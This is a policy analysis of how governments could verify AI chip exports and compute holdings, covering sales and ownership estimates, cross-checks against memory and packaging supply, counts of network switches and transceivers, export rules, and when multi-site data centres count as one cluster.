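A government could start checking exported chips without waiting for a global system. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce within about a year, including checks on whether the chips are still where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could carry out the checks itself or leave them to exporters or accredited auditors. Auditors can use a registry to find out which serial numbers to look for, and signed messages from the chips could later make some visits unnecessary.

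### Chips sold before a registry existed

A registry that enrols chips at the factory omits those sold before it began. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not even be able to find them. The problem is now far larger. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s.

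Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter the system through declarations when an agreement begins. An agency can compare each declaration with the sellers' invoices, but the owner can easily explain any shortfall by saying the missing chips were scrapped. AI chips typically last three to six years, so some sold in 2022 have already gone to recyclers, and no rule required anyone to keep proof. The agency could set a plausible loss rate for each model and year of sale and ask for evidence only when an owner claims higher losses.

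These older chips will soon be a minority. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Sales were a little over 10 million H100e in 2025, so at that rate they would reach about 25 million in 2026 and 63 million in 2027. Chips sold before 2026, about 20 million H100e in total, would then make up 44% of everything sold by the end of 2026 and 19% a year later. But together they would still have about 400 times the computing power at which the 2023 US order made a cluster reportable.

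### Estimating sales and owners from company accounts

Sellers' invoices are private, so outsiders have to work from published accounts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses this calculation for each quarter:

chips sold = revenue from AI computing hardware × share from one model ÷ average price

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue up to October 2025 to H100 and H200 chips, excluding versions made for China. At $30,000 each, that would be 4.2 million chips, and at $25,000 it would be 5 million. Huang's figure was 4 million, and Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million. For the newer Blackwell chips, the model gives 2.54 million, about 15% below the 3 million Huang disclosed. These are the best-documented chips in the industry, so 15% is probably close to the smallest error this method can achieve.

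Other companies publish less, and Epoch AI adapts the method to whatever they disclose.

| Designer | Main evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue, prices, Huang's statements | 4.3 million H100s and H200s, 2.54 million Blackwells by October 2025 |
| Google | Revenue of its supplier Broadcom, modelled price | About 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon | Company statement | 1.4 million Trainium2s by the end of 2025 |
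| Huawei | Outside analysts | About 800,000 Ascends in 2025 |
| Cambricon | Annual report | About 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025 |

AMD has said only that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Its main model that year, the MI300X, cost between $10,000 and $15,000, so $5 billion would have bought 330,000 to 500,000 of them. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and chips from several start-ups, which it believes provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

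Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals where it can, and most run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If the central estimate for one chip model in one quarter is 100,000 chips, the true number could easily be 67,000 or 150,000. The totals also include chips that owners have since scrapped.

To find out who owns the chips, Epoch AI divides these sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' reports and its own data-centre research. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Nearly 4 million of that is in TPUs (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026)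 puts at a further 660,000 H100e.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing power, rather than numbers of chips. They include 1.12 million for China, yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone produced about 1.25 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025. Read as H100e, 1.12 million is 5.5% of the total, which matches Epoch AI's "just over 5%". The mistake matters for planning inspections, because computing power does not indicate how many devices there are to find. For example, between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100e.

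On these figures, Epoch AI could name the owners of 78% of the computing power. Chinese companies as a group owned another 5.5%, and 17% fell under "Other". Most of "Other" is probably unremarkable, since Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and national laboratories. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated "Other" by about 1 million H100e. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, the true share of "Other" was nearer 12%.

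Epoch AI treats whichever company appears to control the chips as their owner, even if investors or a joint venture legally own part of them. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. A regulator deciding whom to fine would have to establish legal ownership separately.

These ownership figures run only to the end of 2025, although Epoch AI updated its sales database in November 2026. If sales did grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the world total will reach about 45 million H100e by the end of December. An ownership table can therefore cover less than half of the world's AI computing power within a year of its date.

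### Checking the totals against memory and packaging

Estimates based on revenue, like declarations, depend on what chip companies choose to disclose. Data from component makers provide a separate check. Nearly all advanced accelerators need HBM and advanced packaging, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. They used only about 10% of advanced processor wafers, because phones and computers need those too. Wafers are therefore a poor basis for the check, since a 10% error in the total count would be about as large as the number used for AI chips.

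For memory, the calculation is:

accelerators = (HBM delivered − HBM added to stock) × share surviving packaging ÷ HBM per accelerator

Suppose a designer declares one million B300s, Nvidia's late-2025 model, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM. If 90% of packages survive, the designer needed 320 million gigabytes. The memory makers recorded deliveries of 352 million. The extra 32 million would be enough for 100,000 more accelerators.

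Before accusing anyone, the agency should check the packaging yield. With 352 million gigabytes of memory, a yield of 85% gives 1.04 million accelerators, and 95% gives 1.16 million. The size of the discrepancy therefore depends heavily on the yield, which only TSMC and its customers know. Epoch AI uses 95–99% for the established version of CoWoS and a lower yield for the newer version in Blackwell chips. A regulator with access to the packaging plant's scrap records could use the actual yield instead of an estimate.

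Unused memory could also account for the whole gap. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI's central assumptions imply that about $1.4 billion of this was HBM for AI chips. At $15 a gigabyte, that is enough memory for about 330,000 B300s that had not yet been built.

When the agency compares memory with accelerator sales, it must also allow for the time between packaging the memory and selling the accelerator, which Epoch AI assumes is about eight weeks. For 300,000 accelerators sold between April and June, Epoch AI assigns the memory for 200,000 of them to the previous quarter. If the agency compared memory and sales within the same quarter, it would find a false surplus of memory whenever production was rising.

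The method has already detected Chinese companies stockpiling HBM ahead of US limits on sales to China, which were due at the end of December 2024. In the last quarter of that year, buyers other than the four US designers received 36% of the world's HBM by value, up sharply from the quarter before. Their share fell to 15% in the following quarter. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so this was enough for 1.75 million of them before packaging losses.

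A small leftover can still represent many chips. The four designers left about $3.5 billion of HBM to everyone else in 2025, enough for roughly 730,000 B300s at $15 a gigabyte and a 90% yield. Much of it surely went to known companies that Epoch AI does not track, or into storage. The check can therefore expose an error of a million accelerators in the world total, but it is nearly useless for finding a few thousand.

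Epoch AI's version is also not fully independent of what it tests. It infers HBM output from suppliers' revenue and analysts' estimates of market share, and it infers demand from its own estimates of chip sales. It estimates Nvidia's packaging demand in 2024 at 187,000 wafers, close to the bank JP Morgan's 192,000, though analysts may rely on the same industry contacts. The estimates for Google's TPUs differ more, at 51,000 and 70,000 wafers, perhaps because JP Morgan's includes other chips that Broadcom supplies. Government inspectors could do better by asking the memory makers how many gigabytes they delivered and TSMC how many packages it finished, since neither count depends on prices.

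### Chips that are hard to count from sales

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums mostly go into the designer's own data centres, so they have no market price, and unfinished stock does not appear in the designer's accounts. Google pays Broadcom for its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates their number by dividing Broadcom's revenue from them, roughly $12 billion in 2025, by an estimated price per chip. It calculates that price from the cost of parts and an assumed profit margin. The estimate depends heavily on which TPU models Google was buying. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and their computing power by 36%.

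Amazon's chips were even harder to count. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2s at about 2.5 million, largely from the size of two data centres and guesses about what share of all Trainium2s they held. Amazon then announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which cut the world count by more than a million chips. For chips like these, an agency would do best to compare the owner's asset register with the packaging plant's output for that design.

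Chinese-made chips are hard to count because foreign agencies have little access to the factories. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). The lower estimate may cover only chips made entirely in China, as Huawei had also been using processor dies from TSMC and imported memory. Foreign suppliers' records offered a check on Huawei's output while it used those parts, but they will become less useful as Chinese companies replace them with their own. Cambricon discloses more because it is a listed company. It reported producing 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436, so about 10,000 should have gone into inventory.

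This uncertainty hardly affects the world total, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But it matters a great deal for a treaty with China, because an error of several hundred thousand Ascend chips would be a large part of the national inventory.

A count based on revenue can miss accelerators supplied as warranty replacements, because the manufacturer may receive no payment for them, although the packaging plant will have a record of them. Operators also keep spares. If the owner of 100,000 accelerators holds 2% in reserve, a form that covers only machines in service would omit 2,000 working chips.

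Chips sold second-hand stay in the count but under the wrong owner, because estimates from company accounts generally credit a chip to its first buyer. As large cloud companies replace older models, more of these chips will pass to small firms that publish no accounts. Without a registry, the only records of the sales will be in the files of the buyer, the seller and perhaps a broker.

Many chips are also waiting to be sold or installed. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, apparently intended for China. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude these and all other unsold chips. Chips that have been sold may not be running yet either. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and installation can take weeks or months more. If the average delay was two months, about 1.7 million H100e of the computing power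 sold in 2025 was in factories, lorries and half-finished buildings at any one time. An agency can avoid missing these chips or counting them twice by fixing one date for all declarations and making the seller report every chip whose buyer has not yet confirmed receipt.

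## Recording interconnects and network equipment

An owner with 50,000 accelerators can use them all for one training run only if a fast enough network joins them. A list of the network equipment therefore helps an agency judge what the chips could do together. It also gives the agency a second set of numbers to compare with the declared number of chips. However, ordinary data centres buy much of the same equipment, and far more companies sell it than sell accelerators.

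### Links within a rack or pod

Nvidia's NVLink switches let every GPU in a rack exchange data with every other at full speed. For the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, Nvidia lists a bandwidth of 3 terabytes a second per GPU, counting both directions, and 216 terabytes a second for all 72 GPUs. Nvidia's NVLink page, which is marked as preliminary, still gives the older figures of 3.6 and 260. An agency that copied those into its specification table would overstate the rack's internal bandwidth by a fifth.

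Only Nvidia makes NVLink switches, and they ship inside the racks, so an agency can roughly count the switches by counting the racks. They have little use outside AI and scientific computing. Nvidia also offers a version of the technology, NVLink Fusion, to companies that design their own chips, so an NVLink switch does not prove that the accelerators around it are Nvidia's.

Google's TPUs connect directly to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. In the TPU v4, an older model, each rack holds 64 chips joined by copper, and optical links between racks run through 48 optical circuit switches, connecting 4,096 chips in total (Jouppi and Swing, 2023). An optical circuit switch redirects light from one fibre to another without turning it into an electrical signal. It has no data speed of its own, so an inventory form should record its number of ports. According to Lockwood's online summary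 of Google's documentation, the switches can rearrange the grid in ten seconds. A wiring diagram could therefore become outdated during an inspection.

The pods have since grown. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* lists 9,600 chips in a pod of the newer TPU 8t, and another network, Virgo, connects more than 134,000 of these chips. Amazon's equivalents are NeuronLink, which connects Trainium chips to one another, and the Elastic Fabric Adapter, a network card for traffic between servers. As with the chips, an agency would have to rely on Google's and Amazon's asset registers to record this equipment.

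Scale-up links are also becoming harder to tell from ordinary networks. Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) reports that Marvell has stopped developing dedicated switches for UALink, an open rival to NVLink, because its main customers chose Ethernet. A UALink switch in a shipment would have been good evidence of accelerators nearby, but Ethernet switches are used in all kinds of networks. NVLink still dominates scale-up networks, but Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-end Switch Sales to Approach $1 Trillion* (2026) forecasts that Ethernet will lead there too by the end of the decade.

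### Equipment between racks

A network card connects a server to the scale-out network. Its traffic passes through InfiniBand or Ethernet switches, over copper cables for short distances and optical fibre for longer ones. Each end of an optical link needs a transceiver to convert between electrical signals and light.

| Equipment | Highest current speed | Main makers | Identifier | Uses outside AI |
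|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink switch | 3 TB/s per GPU, both directions | Nvidia | Serial number | Scientific computing |
| Google's and Amazon's chip-to-chip links | Depends on the chip | Google, Amazon | Usually only that of the chip or board | Almost none |
| Optical circuit switch | No fixed speed | Google, several optics companies | Serial number | Some general data-centre networks |
| Network card | 1.6 Tb/s per GPU | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD | Serial number, hardware address for each port | All kinds of servers |
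| InfiniBand switch | 800 Gb/s per port | Nvidia | Serial number, hardware addresses | Scientific supercomputers |
| Ethernet switch | 1.6 Tb/s per port | Celestica, Nvidia, Arista, Cisco | Serial number, hardware addresses | All kinds of data centres |
| Optical transceiver | 1.6 Tb/s | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Serial number in the module's memory | Telecoms, ordinary cloud services |
| Copper cable | 1.6 Tb/s | Amphenol, Molex, Credo | Often a serial number in the plug's memory | All kinds of data centres |

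The fastest Ethernet switches, with 1.6-terabit ports, are new, and most of the installed equipment is slower. DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) reports shipments of more than a million 1.6-terabit ports in the third quarter of 2026.

The identifiers vary in quality. A switch can read the serial numbers of the transceivers plugged into it, so an operator could export thousands of them within minutes. But sellers of low-cost transceivers routinely rewrite a module's memory so that a particular brand of switch will accept the module, and someone could change a serial number the same way. Loose optical fibres may have no serial number.

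### What a network record should contain

For each cluster, the owner should record how many ports each type of switch has, how fast they are, and how many are in use. The owner should also record the topology (which devices connect to which) and the bandwidth available to each accelerator.

Bandwidth figures can mislead in a similar way to chip speeds. Nvidia says each Rubin GPU has 0.2 terabytes a second of network-card capacity, but the specification sheet gives 0.45. Counting both directions accounts for 0.4 of that, and the remaining 0.05 matches the GPU's share of a second card, BlueField, in the same tray. Similarly, StorageReview puts the capacity of Google's Virgo network at 47 petabits a second across a line dividing the network in half. That is about 700 gigabits a second per chip if the figure covers one direction, or 350 if it covers both. An inventory form should record bandwidth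 in gigabits per second, in one direction, for the cards that carry training traffic.

The last item is oversubscription, which is how far the network falls short of full speed when every accelerator sends data at once. If a switch has 48 ports facing accelerators and 16 facing the rest of the network, all at the same speed, its oversubscription is 3 to 1. With 32 ports on each side, it is 1 to 1. Engineers call a network built this way throughout "non-blocking".

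These numbers can be used to estimate roughly how well a group of chips could handle one large job. For example, if each copy of a 405-billion-parameter model is spread over 128 accelerators, each accelerator holds about 3.2 billion parameters. During training, it has to combine its corrections to them with those from its counterparts in the other copies. At two bytes per correction, that is 6.3 gigabytes. With the usual method, each accelerator sends about twice as much, 12.7 gigabytes, in every training step. A 400-gigabit port carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes about a quarter of a second.

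With 7 to 1 oversubscription, the same exchange could take 1.8 seconds, and with 100 to 1 it could take 25 seconds. If the calculations in each step last six seconds, a 1.8-second exchange is tolerable, especially since engineers can overlap much of the communication with the calculations. A 25-second exchange would leave the accelerators idle most of the time.

Meta reports that the cluster it used to train Llama 3.1 had 7-to-1 oversubscription in the top layer of its network. An agency therefore should not treat moderate oversubscription as evidence that chips cannot work together. A non-blocking network is good evidence that they can, and that the owner paid a lot to make it possible.

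Owners can also rewire a cluster after declaring it. With ordinary switches, rewiring requires workers and new cables, so it may take days or weeks. An agency should ask for the largest group of accelerators that the installed equipment could connect, as well as the groups it connects today.

### How many parts a cluster needs

The fat tree, a common design for non-blocking networks, has several tiers of identical switches. With three tiers of 64-port switches, it serves up to 64³ ÷ 4 = 65,536 endpoints. An endpoint is one network port on a server, and for now each accelerator has one.

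Each first-tier switch uses 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for the tier above, so the first tier needs 65,536 ÷ 32 = 2,048 switches. The second tier also splits its ports evenly and needs another 2,048. The third tier has nothing above it and can use all 64 ports of each switch for the tier below, so 1,024 are enough. The total is 5,120. For a full three-tier network of this kind, the general rule is:

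switches = 5 × endpoints ÷ ports per switch

The network has 65,536 links from the accelerators to the first tier of switches and the same number between each pair of neighbouring tiers, for a total of 196,608. If every link is optical, with a transceiver at each end, the network needs 393,216 transceivers, or six per endpoint.

Real clusters depart from this design in ways that change the count a great deal. The table keeps the number of accelerators at 65,536.

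| Design | Switches | Separate transceivers |
|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, all links optical | 5,120 | 393,216 |
| Copper between accelerators and first tier | 5,120 | 262,144 |
| Two full-speed ports per accelerator, two parallel networks | 10,240 | 786,432 |
| Co-packaged optics in every switch | 5,120 | 65,536 |
| Ports split eight ways, eight parallel two-tier networks | 3,072 | 262,144 |
| First tier 3 to 1 oversubscribed, all links optical | About 2,390 | About 218,000 |

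Co-packaged optics convert signals to light inside the switch, next to its main chip, instead of in separate transceivers. In the basic design, five of the six transceivers per endpoint sit in switches, so only the one in the network card would remain. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) forecasts modest use of co-packaged optics in 2026 and tens of millions of ports a year by 2030. An executive at the switch maker Arista thinks better copper links could delay adoption, according to MarketBeat's *Arista Networks Reaffirms $18.5 Billion Outlook*. Both co-packaged optics and better copper links would reduce the number of separate transceivers that clusters need. Many co-packaged switches draw their light from replaceable laser modules, which an agency could count instead.

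Splitting ports is less familiar but matters just as much. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chip handles 102.4 terabits a second, according to TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* (2026), enough for 64 ports of 1.6 terabits or 512 ports of 200 gigabits. A two-tier network of 512-port switches can serve 131,072 endpoints. An engineer can split each accelerator's 1.6-terabit connection into eight 200-gigabit links and connect each link to a separate two-tier network. This keeps each accelerator's total bandwidth the same and uses 40% fewer switches. Google's Virgo network also splits its ports. SemiAnalysis posts republished by PulseAugur describe a two-layer network in which each 800-gigabit transceiver serves eight 100-gigabit links.

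The rule does not work for links inside a TPU pod. Lockwood gives 6,144 optical links for a TPU v4 pod of 4,096 chips, or 1.5 per chip. Each link needs a transceiver only at the rack end, because the optical circuit switch does not convert the light to an electrical signal. An agency therefore needs a separate parts list for each main design.

### Testing a declaration against the parts

Nvidia says it is working with the company Noetra on a Japanese national AI site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill 382 racks. If each GPU had one 1.6-terabit connection to a non-blocking, three-tier network of 64-port switches, the site would need about 2,150 switches. With ports split eight ways, it would need about 1,290. A declaration of 1,500 switches would be unremarkable because it falls between these estimates.

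A declaration of 4,000 switches would be harder to explain, because that many could serve 51,200 GPUs. The owner might be hiding 23,700 GPUs, but it might also have built two parallel networks or counted the front-end network, which links servers to users and storage. In *Agentic AI and Inference to Supercharge Front-End Networks Growth* (2026), Dell'Oro Group expects AI-related construction to increase the use of 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit switches in front-end networks too, so a switch's speed is no longer enough to determine what it is for.

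Owners also buy early, so surplus switches may be for a building that does not exist yet. 李 (2026), in *从光模块到光传输，AI竞赛为何离不开中国供应链？*, reports that more and more operators are reserving optical parts and equipment one to two years ahead because of shortages. Other surplus switches may be left over from an upgrade and stored on the same site for a while. InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) attributes a significant part of the demand to upgrades of existing clusters.

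Suppose instead that the owner declared only 600 switches, too few for a non-blocking network of 27,500 GPUs even with split ports. The GPUs might run finished models in small groups, the network might be heavily oversubscribed, or the site might be unfinished. Arista's finance chief says companies install network equipment relatively late in a data centre's construction, so a survey before then could find racks of GPUs with few switches. Shortages could prolong the period with few switches.

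More suspiciously, a low count could mean that the owner has left out the switches that join several small clusters into one large one, perhaps to stay below a reporting threshold. An inspector could check for this by looking at the uplink ports on the declared switches. If half the ports on each first-tier switch have cables leading out of the room, the missing tiers are at the other end of those cables.

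Because designs vary so much, an agency can learn very little from a 20% mismatch, but a mismatch of a factor of two justifies a visit. Like the stock equation, the test cannot detect a cluster whose chips and switches are both missing from the declaration.

### Why this equipment is harder to trace than accelerators

In late 2023, InfiniBand had more than 80% of the market for switches in AI back-end networks, which connect accelerators, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). At that time, an agency could have obtained most of the sales records from Nvidia, which dominates InfiniBand. Dell'Oro Group estimates that Ethernet's share of these sales had reached about two-thirds by the first quarter of 2026.

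Ethernet has many more sellers. Celestica and Nvidia together had about half of Ethernet switch sales in AI clusters in 2025, with Arista third, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). Buyers want more suppliers, partly because no single supplier can deliver enough. Nvidia led the wider market for data-centre Ethernet switches by revenue in early 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Liang's *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches* (2026). Its rivals include Cisco, Huawei and HPE.

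IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies favour unbranded switches from contract manufacturers. The buyer may specify the hardware and supply its own software, so no well-known brand has a customer record for the switch.

A large share of switches is also unrelated to training. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports that sales for AI back-end networks overtook those for front-end networks only in the second quarter of 2026. Scale-up networks are now adding to Ethernet volume, and Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) describes Ethernet scale-up systems as entering volume production.

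Transceivers are even harder to inventory, mainly because there are so many. Cignal AI estimates that almost 20 million modules running at 400 gigabits per second or more shipped in the first quarter of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was a little over 42 million, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026). A 1% error in the first-quarter count would be about 200,000 modules, enough for an all-optical, non-blocking network of 33,000 accelerators.

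Cignal AI's report on optical components covers 40 companies, a few of which have since merged. Large buyers used to have two or three transceiver suppliers, but shortages are pushing them towards five to seven, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX*. The products are also largely interchangeable. MarketBeat's *Cisco Systems Sees AI Fueling Optics Growth as Hyperscaler Demand Ramps Up* reports that a Cisco executive has called the optics used between racks a commodity. A buyer who cannot get modules from one company can usually get them from another, or from a reseller.

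### Export and import rules

Export licences produce few records of this equipment. US chip controls also cover the computers and boards that contain the chips, so an NVLink switch inside a rack of controlled GPUs needs the same licence as the rack. A separate switch or transceiver contains no accelerator, so it comes under older parts of the US control list.

One of those, entry 4A003.g, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes a second. An 800-gigabit port is fifty times as fast. But the entry excludes network cards and passive cables, and it may not cover switches designed for general networking either. Such switches usually come under entries for telecommunications or encryption equipment, and exporters can ship many of them to most countries without a licence. Two switches that do the same job in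 a training cluster may therefore have different codes, and a customs officer couldn't tell from either code that the switch was meant for AI.

US import rules are changing faster. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise nearly all electronic products that emit radio waves, even as a side effect, before companies can sell them in the United States. Since 13 October 2026 it has refused products containing certain components from companies on its list of security threats. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC has already barred two products over parts from a Huawei subsidiary. Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* explains that the new rule covers components such as optical transceivers but does not apply to the largest Chinese makers, because they are not on the list. The FCC was also drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers.

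The FCC authorises models, so an agency can use its files to find out which switches and transceivers companies may sell in the United States, but not how many were sold or who bought them. A ban might even make tracing harder if it pushed buyers towards resellers.

### What market researchers know and manufacturers could report

Commercial researchers already sell much of the information that seems hard to obtain. SemiAnalysis' *AI Networking Model* estimates the switches, transceivers and cables that each large buyer installs for every type of accelerator. It covers more than 80 configurations and over 25 suppliers. Dell'Oro Group sells figures for ports shipped, with revenue by region and type of customer, including the top three Chinese cloud companies. Regulators can and should buy such estimates, as investors already can.

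These products do not meet an inspector's needs, though. SemiAnalysis starts with the accelerators a company has deployed and multiplies them by the equipment each one needs. If the accelerator count is too low, the first estimate of switches will be too low as well, so an agency cannot use that estimate to check the accelerator count. SemiAnalysis then compares its result with total sales, but this only checks the market as a whole. A hidden cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need about 780 switches by the three-tier rule, which is too few to detect within the margin of error. Network equipment is also hard to trace.

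A regulator with legal powers could ask manufacturers for information that analysts cannot buy. Switch makers know the serial number, hardware addresses, customer and delivery address of each machine they sell directly. Their support departments may also know where it went later, because owners need software updates and replacement parts. For unbranded switches, the better source is the company that supplied the main chip. Few companies make switch chips fast enough for large AI clusters, and the best known are Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco. If an agency learned that a contract manufacturer had bought 10,000 Tomahawk 6 chips, it could expect enough switches to connect up to 128,000 accelerators at 1.6 terabits per second each in a non-blocking, three-tier network.

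Transceiver makers know their output too, and some publish a little of it. Applied Optoelectronics (2026) says that its factories can make nearly 330,000 transceivers a month, enough for 55,000 endpoints with six transceivers each. But seven of the ten largest suppliers are Chinese, according to rankings that 李 cites from the research firm LightCounting. A US or European regulator could not easily compel them to report.

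Whoever compiles the inventory could ask the transceiver makers' chip suppliers about undeclared modules. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies make about two-thirds of the world's data-centre transceivers, but finds that they rely on signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell. Most fast transceivers contain one such chip, so these two American companies could provide a rough count of the modules that their customers didn't declare. The count would miss some newer transceivers that don't use the chip, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own chips.

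An agency could reasonably list each fast switch with its serial number and location, and record network cards with the servers that contain them. Transceivers and cables are too numerous and too easy to replace to list individually, so the owner could declare totals for each cluster, and an inspector could compare those totals with a list exported from the switches.

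## Deciding when separate data centres count as one cluster

Companies can train one model on accelerators in several data centres, so an inventory that counts each site separately may understate what they could train. Aigazine's *Decentralized AI training* describes a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, split evenly between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training ran at over 96% of its normal speed, so the two sites did the work of about 2,950 GPUs in one building. A site-by-site inventory would list them as two clusters of 1,536 GPUs.

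An agency has to decide which sites to count as one cluster. If its rule is too narrow, an owner can stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a cluster between two towns. If the rule is too broad, all of a large cloud company's data centres become a single entry, and the agency learns little about what any group of chips can do.

### Two systems that span several sites

Microsoft's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* reports that each houses hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Atlanta alone has the computing power of 769,000 H100s, which would take about 340,000 B200s to match. Microsoft says it had to spread the work over distant sites because of the availability of land and power. OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams both use the network, so an agency could not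 tell who is training on it from the owner's name alone.

The scale-across link between the sites is part of a dedicated optical network with 120,000 miles of fibre. Microsoft laid some of this fibre recently and had bought the rest years earlier for other purposes, so an agency that looked only for new cable routes would miss part of the network. The company's descriptions don't give the link's capacity, and the fibre mileage doesn't show how much data the network can carry.

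Announcements can also be unreliable about dates. Microsoft described the two sites as connected in November 2025, but the Wisconsin site officially began operating only in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). An agency relying on the first announcement might have counted a two-site cluster about seven months early.

A single link may involve several companies. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that WhiteFibre has joined two data centres 83 kilometres apart and offers them as one cluster. QTS runs the buildings, and Zayo provides 12 strands of dark fibre, meaning fibre that the customer connects to its own equipment. With one strand for each direction, that makes six pairs. A modern pair can carry tens of terabits a second, so six could carry more than 100 terabits a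 second, but the actual capacity depends on equipment that Zayo may know nothing about. An agency would need to ask the fibre company for the number of strands and the cluster's operator for the installed capacity.

NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) promotes Spectrum-XGS Ethernet for joining distant GPU clusters. A company that buys it probably intends to link sites, although ordinary optical equipment can also link them.

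### How much data has to cross the link

Sites usually share training through data parallelism, with at least one full copy of the model at each site. After every training step, each site combines the gradients (the proposed corrections to the model) from its own accelerators and sends one set to the other site. The amount of data sent between sites therefore depends on the size of the model, not the number of chips.

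time per exchange = parameters × bytes per gradient × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of gradients. That is 16 terabits, which take 16 seconds to send at 1 terabit per second. With more than two sites, each site sends up to twice as much under the standard method. The table assumes that each step takes ten seconds of calculation and that the accelerators wait while the sites exchange data.

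| Link speed | Time per exchange | Time spent computing, exchange every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Tbit/s | 0.16 seconds | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 10 Tbit/s | 1.6 seconds | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 1 Tbit/s | 16 seconds | 38% | 99.7% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 2.7 minutes | 6% | 97% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 0.6% | 76% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | Under 0.1% | 24% |

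If engineers could overlap the exchange completely with the calculations, a link of 1.6 terabits per second between two sites would be enough to exchange gradients every step. Inside a Fairwater site, Microsoft gives each GPU an 800-gigabit-per-second connection, so 200,000 GPUs would have 160,000 terabits per second between them. That is 100,000 times the capacity the link between sites would need. An agency therefore can't rule out a link's use in training just because it is far slower than the networks at either end.

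Larger models need much faster links. Microsoft designed the Fairwater network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. For a model with 200 trillion parameters, each exchange would take 53 minutes at 1 terabit per second and about three seconds at 1 petabit (1,000 terabits) per second. According to Epoch AI, as cited by Aigazine, companies can spread very large training runs over several sites without much extra time or cost if the links carry several petabits per second. Fibre builders are working on that scale. Nokia, which sells optical network equipment, writes that the largest AI companies want hundreds of fully used fibre pairs on a route, and that cables with up to 3,456 pairs are becoming more common.

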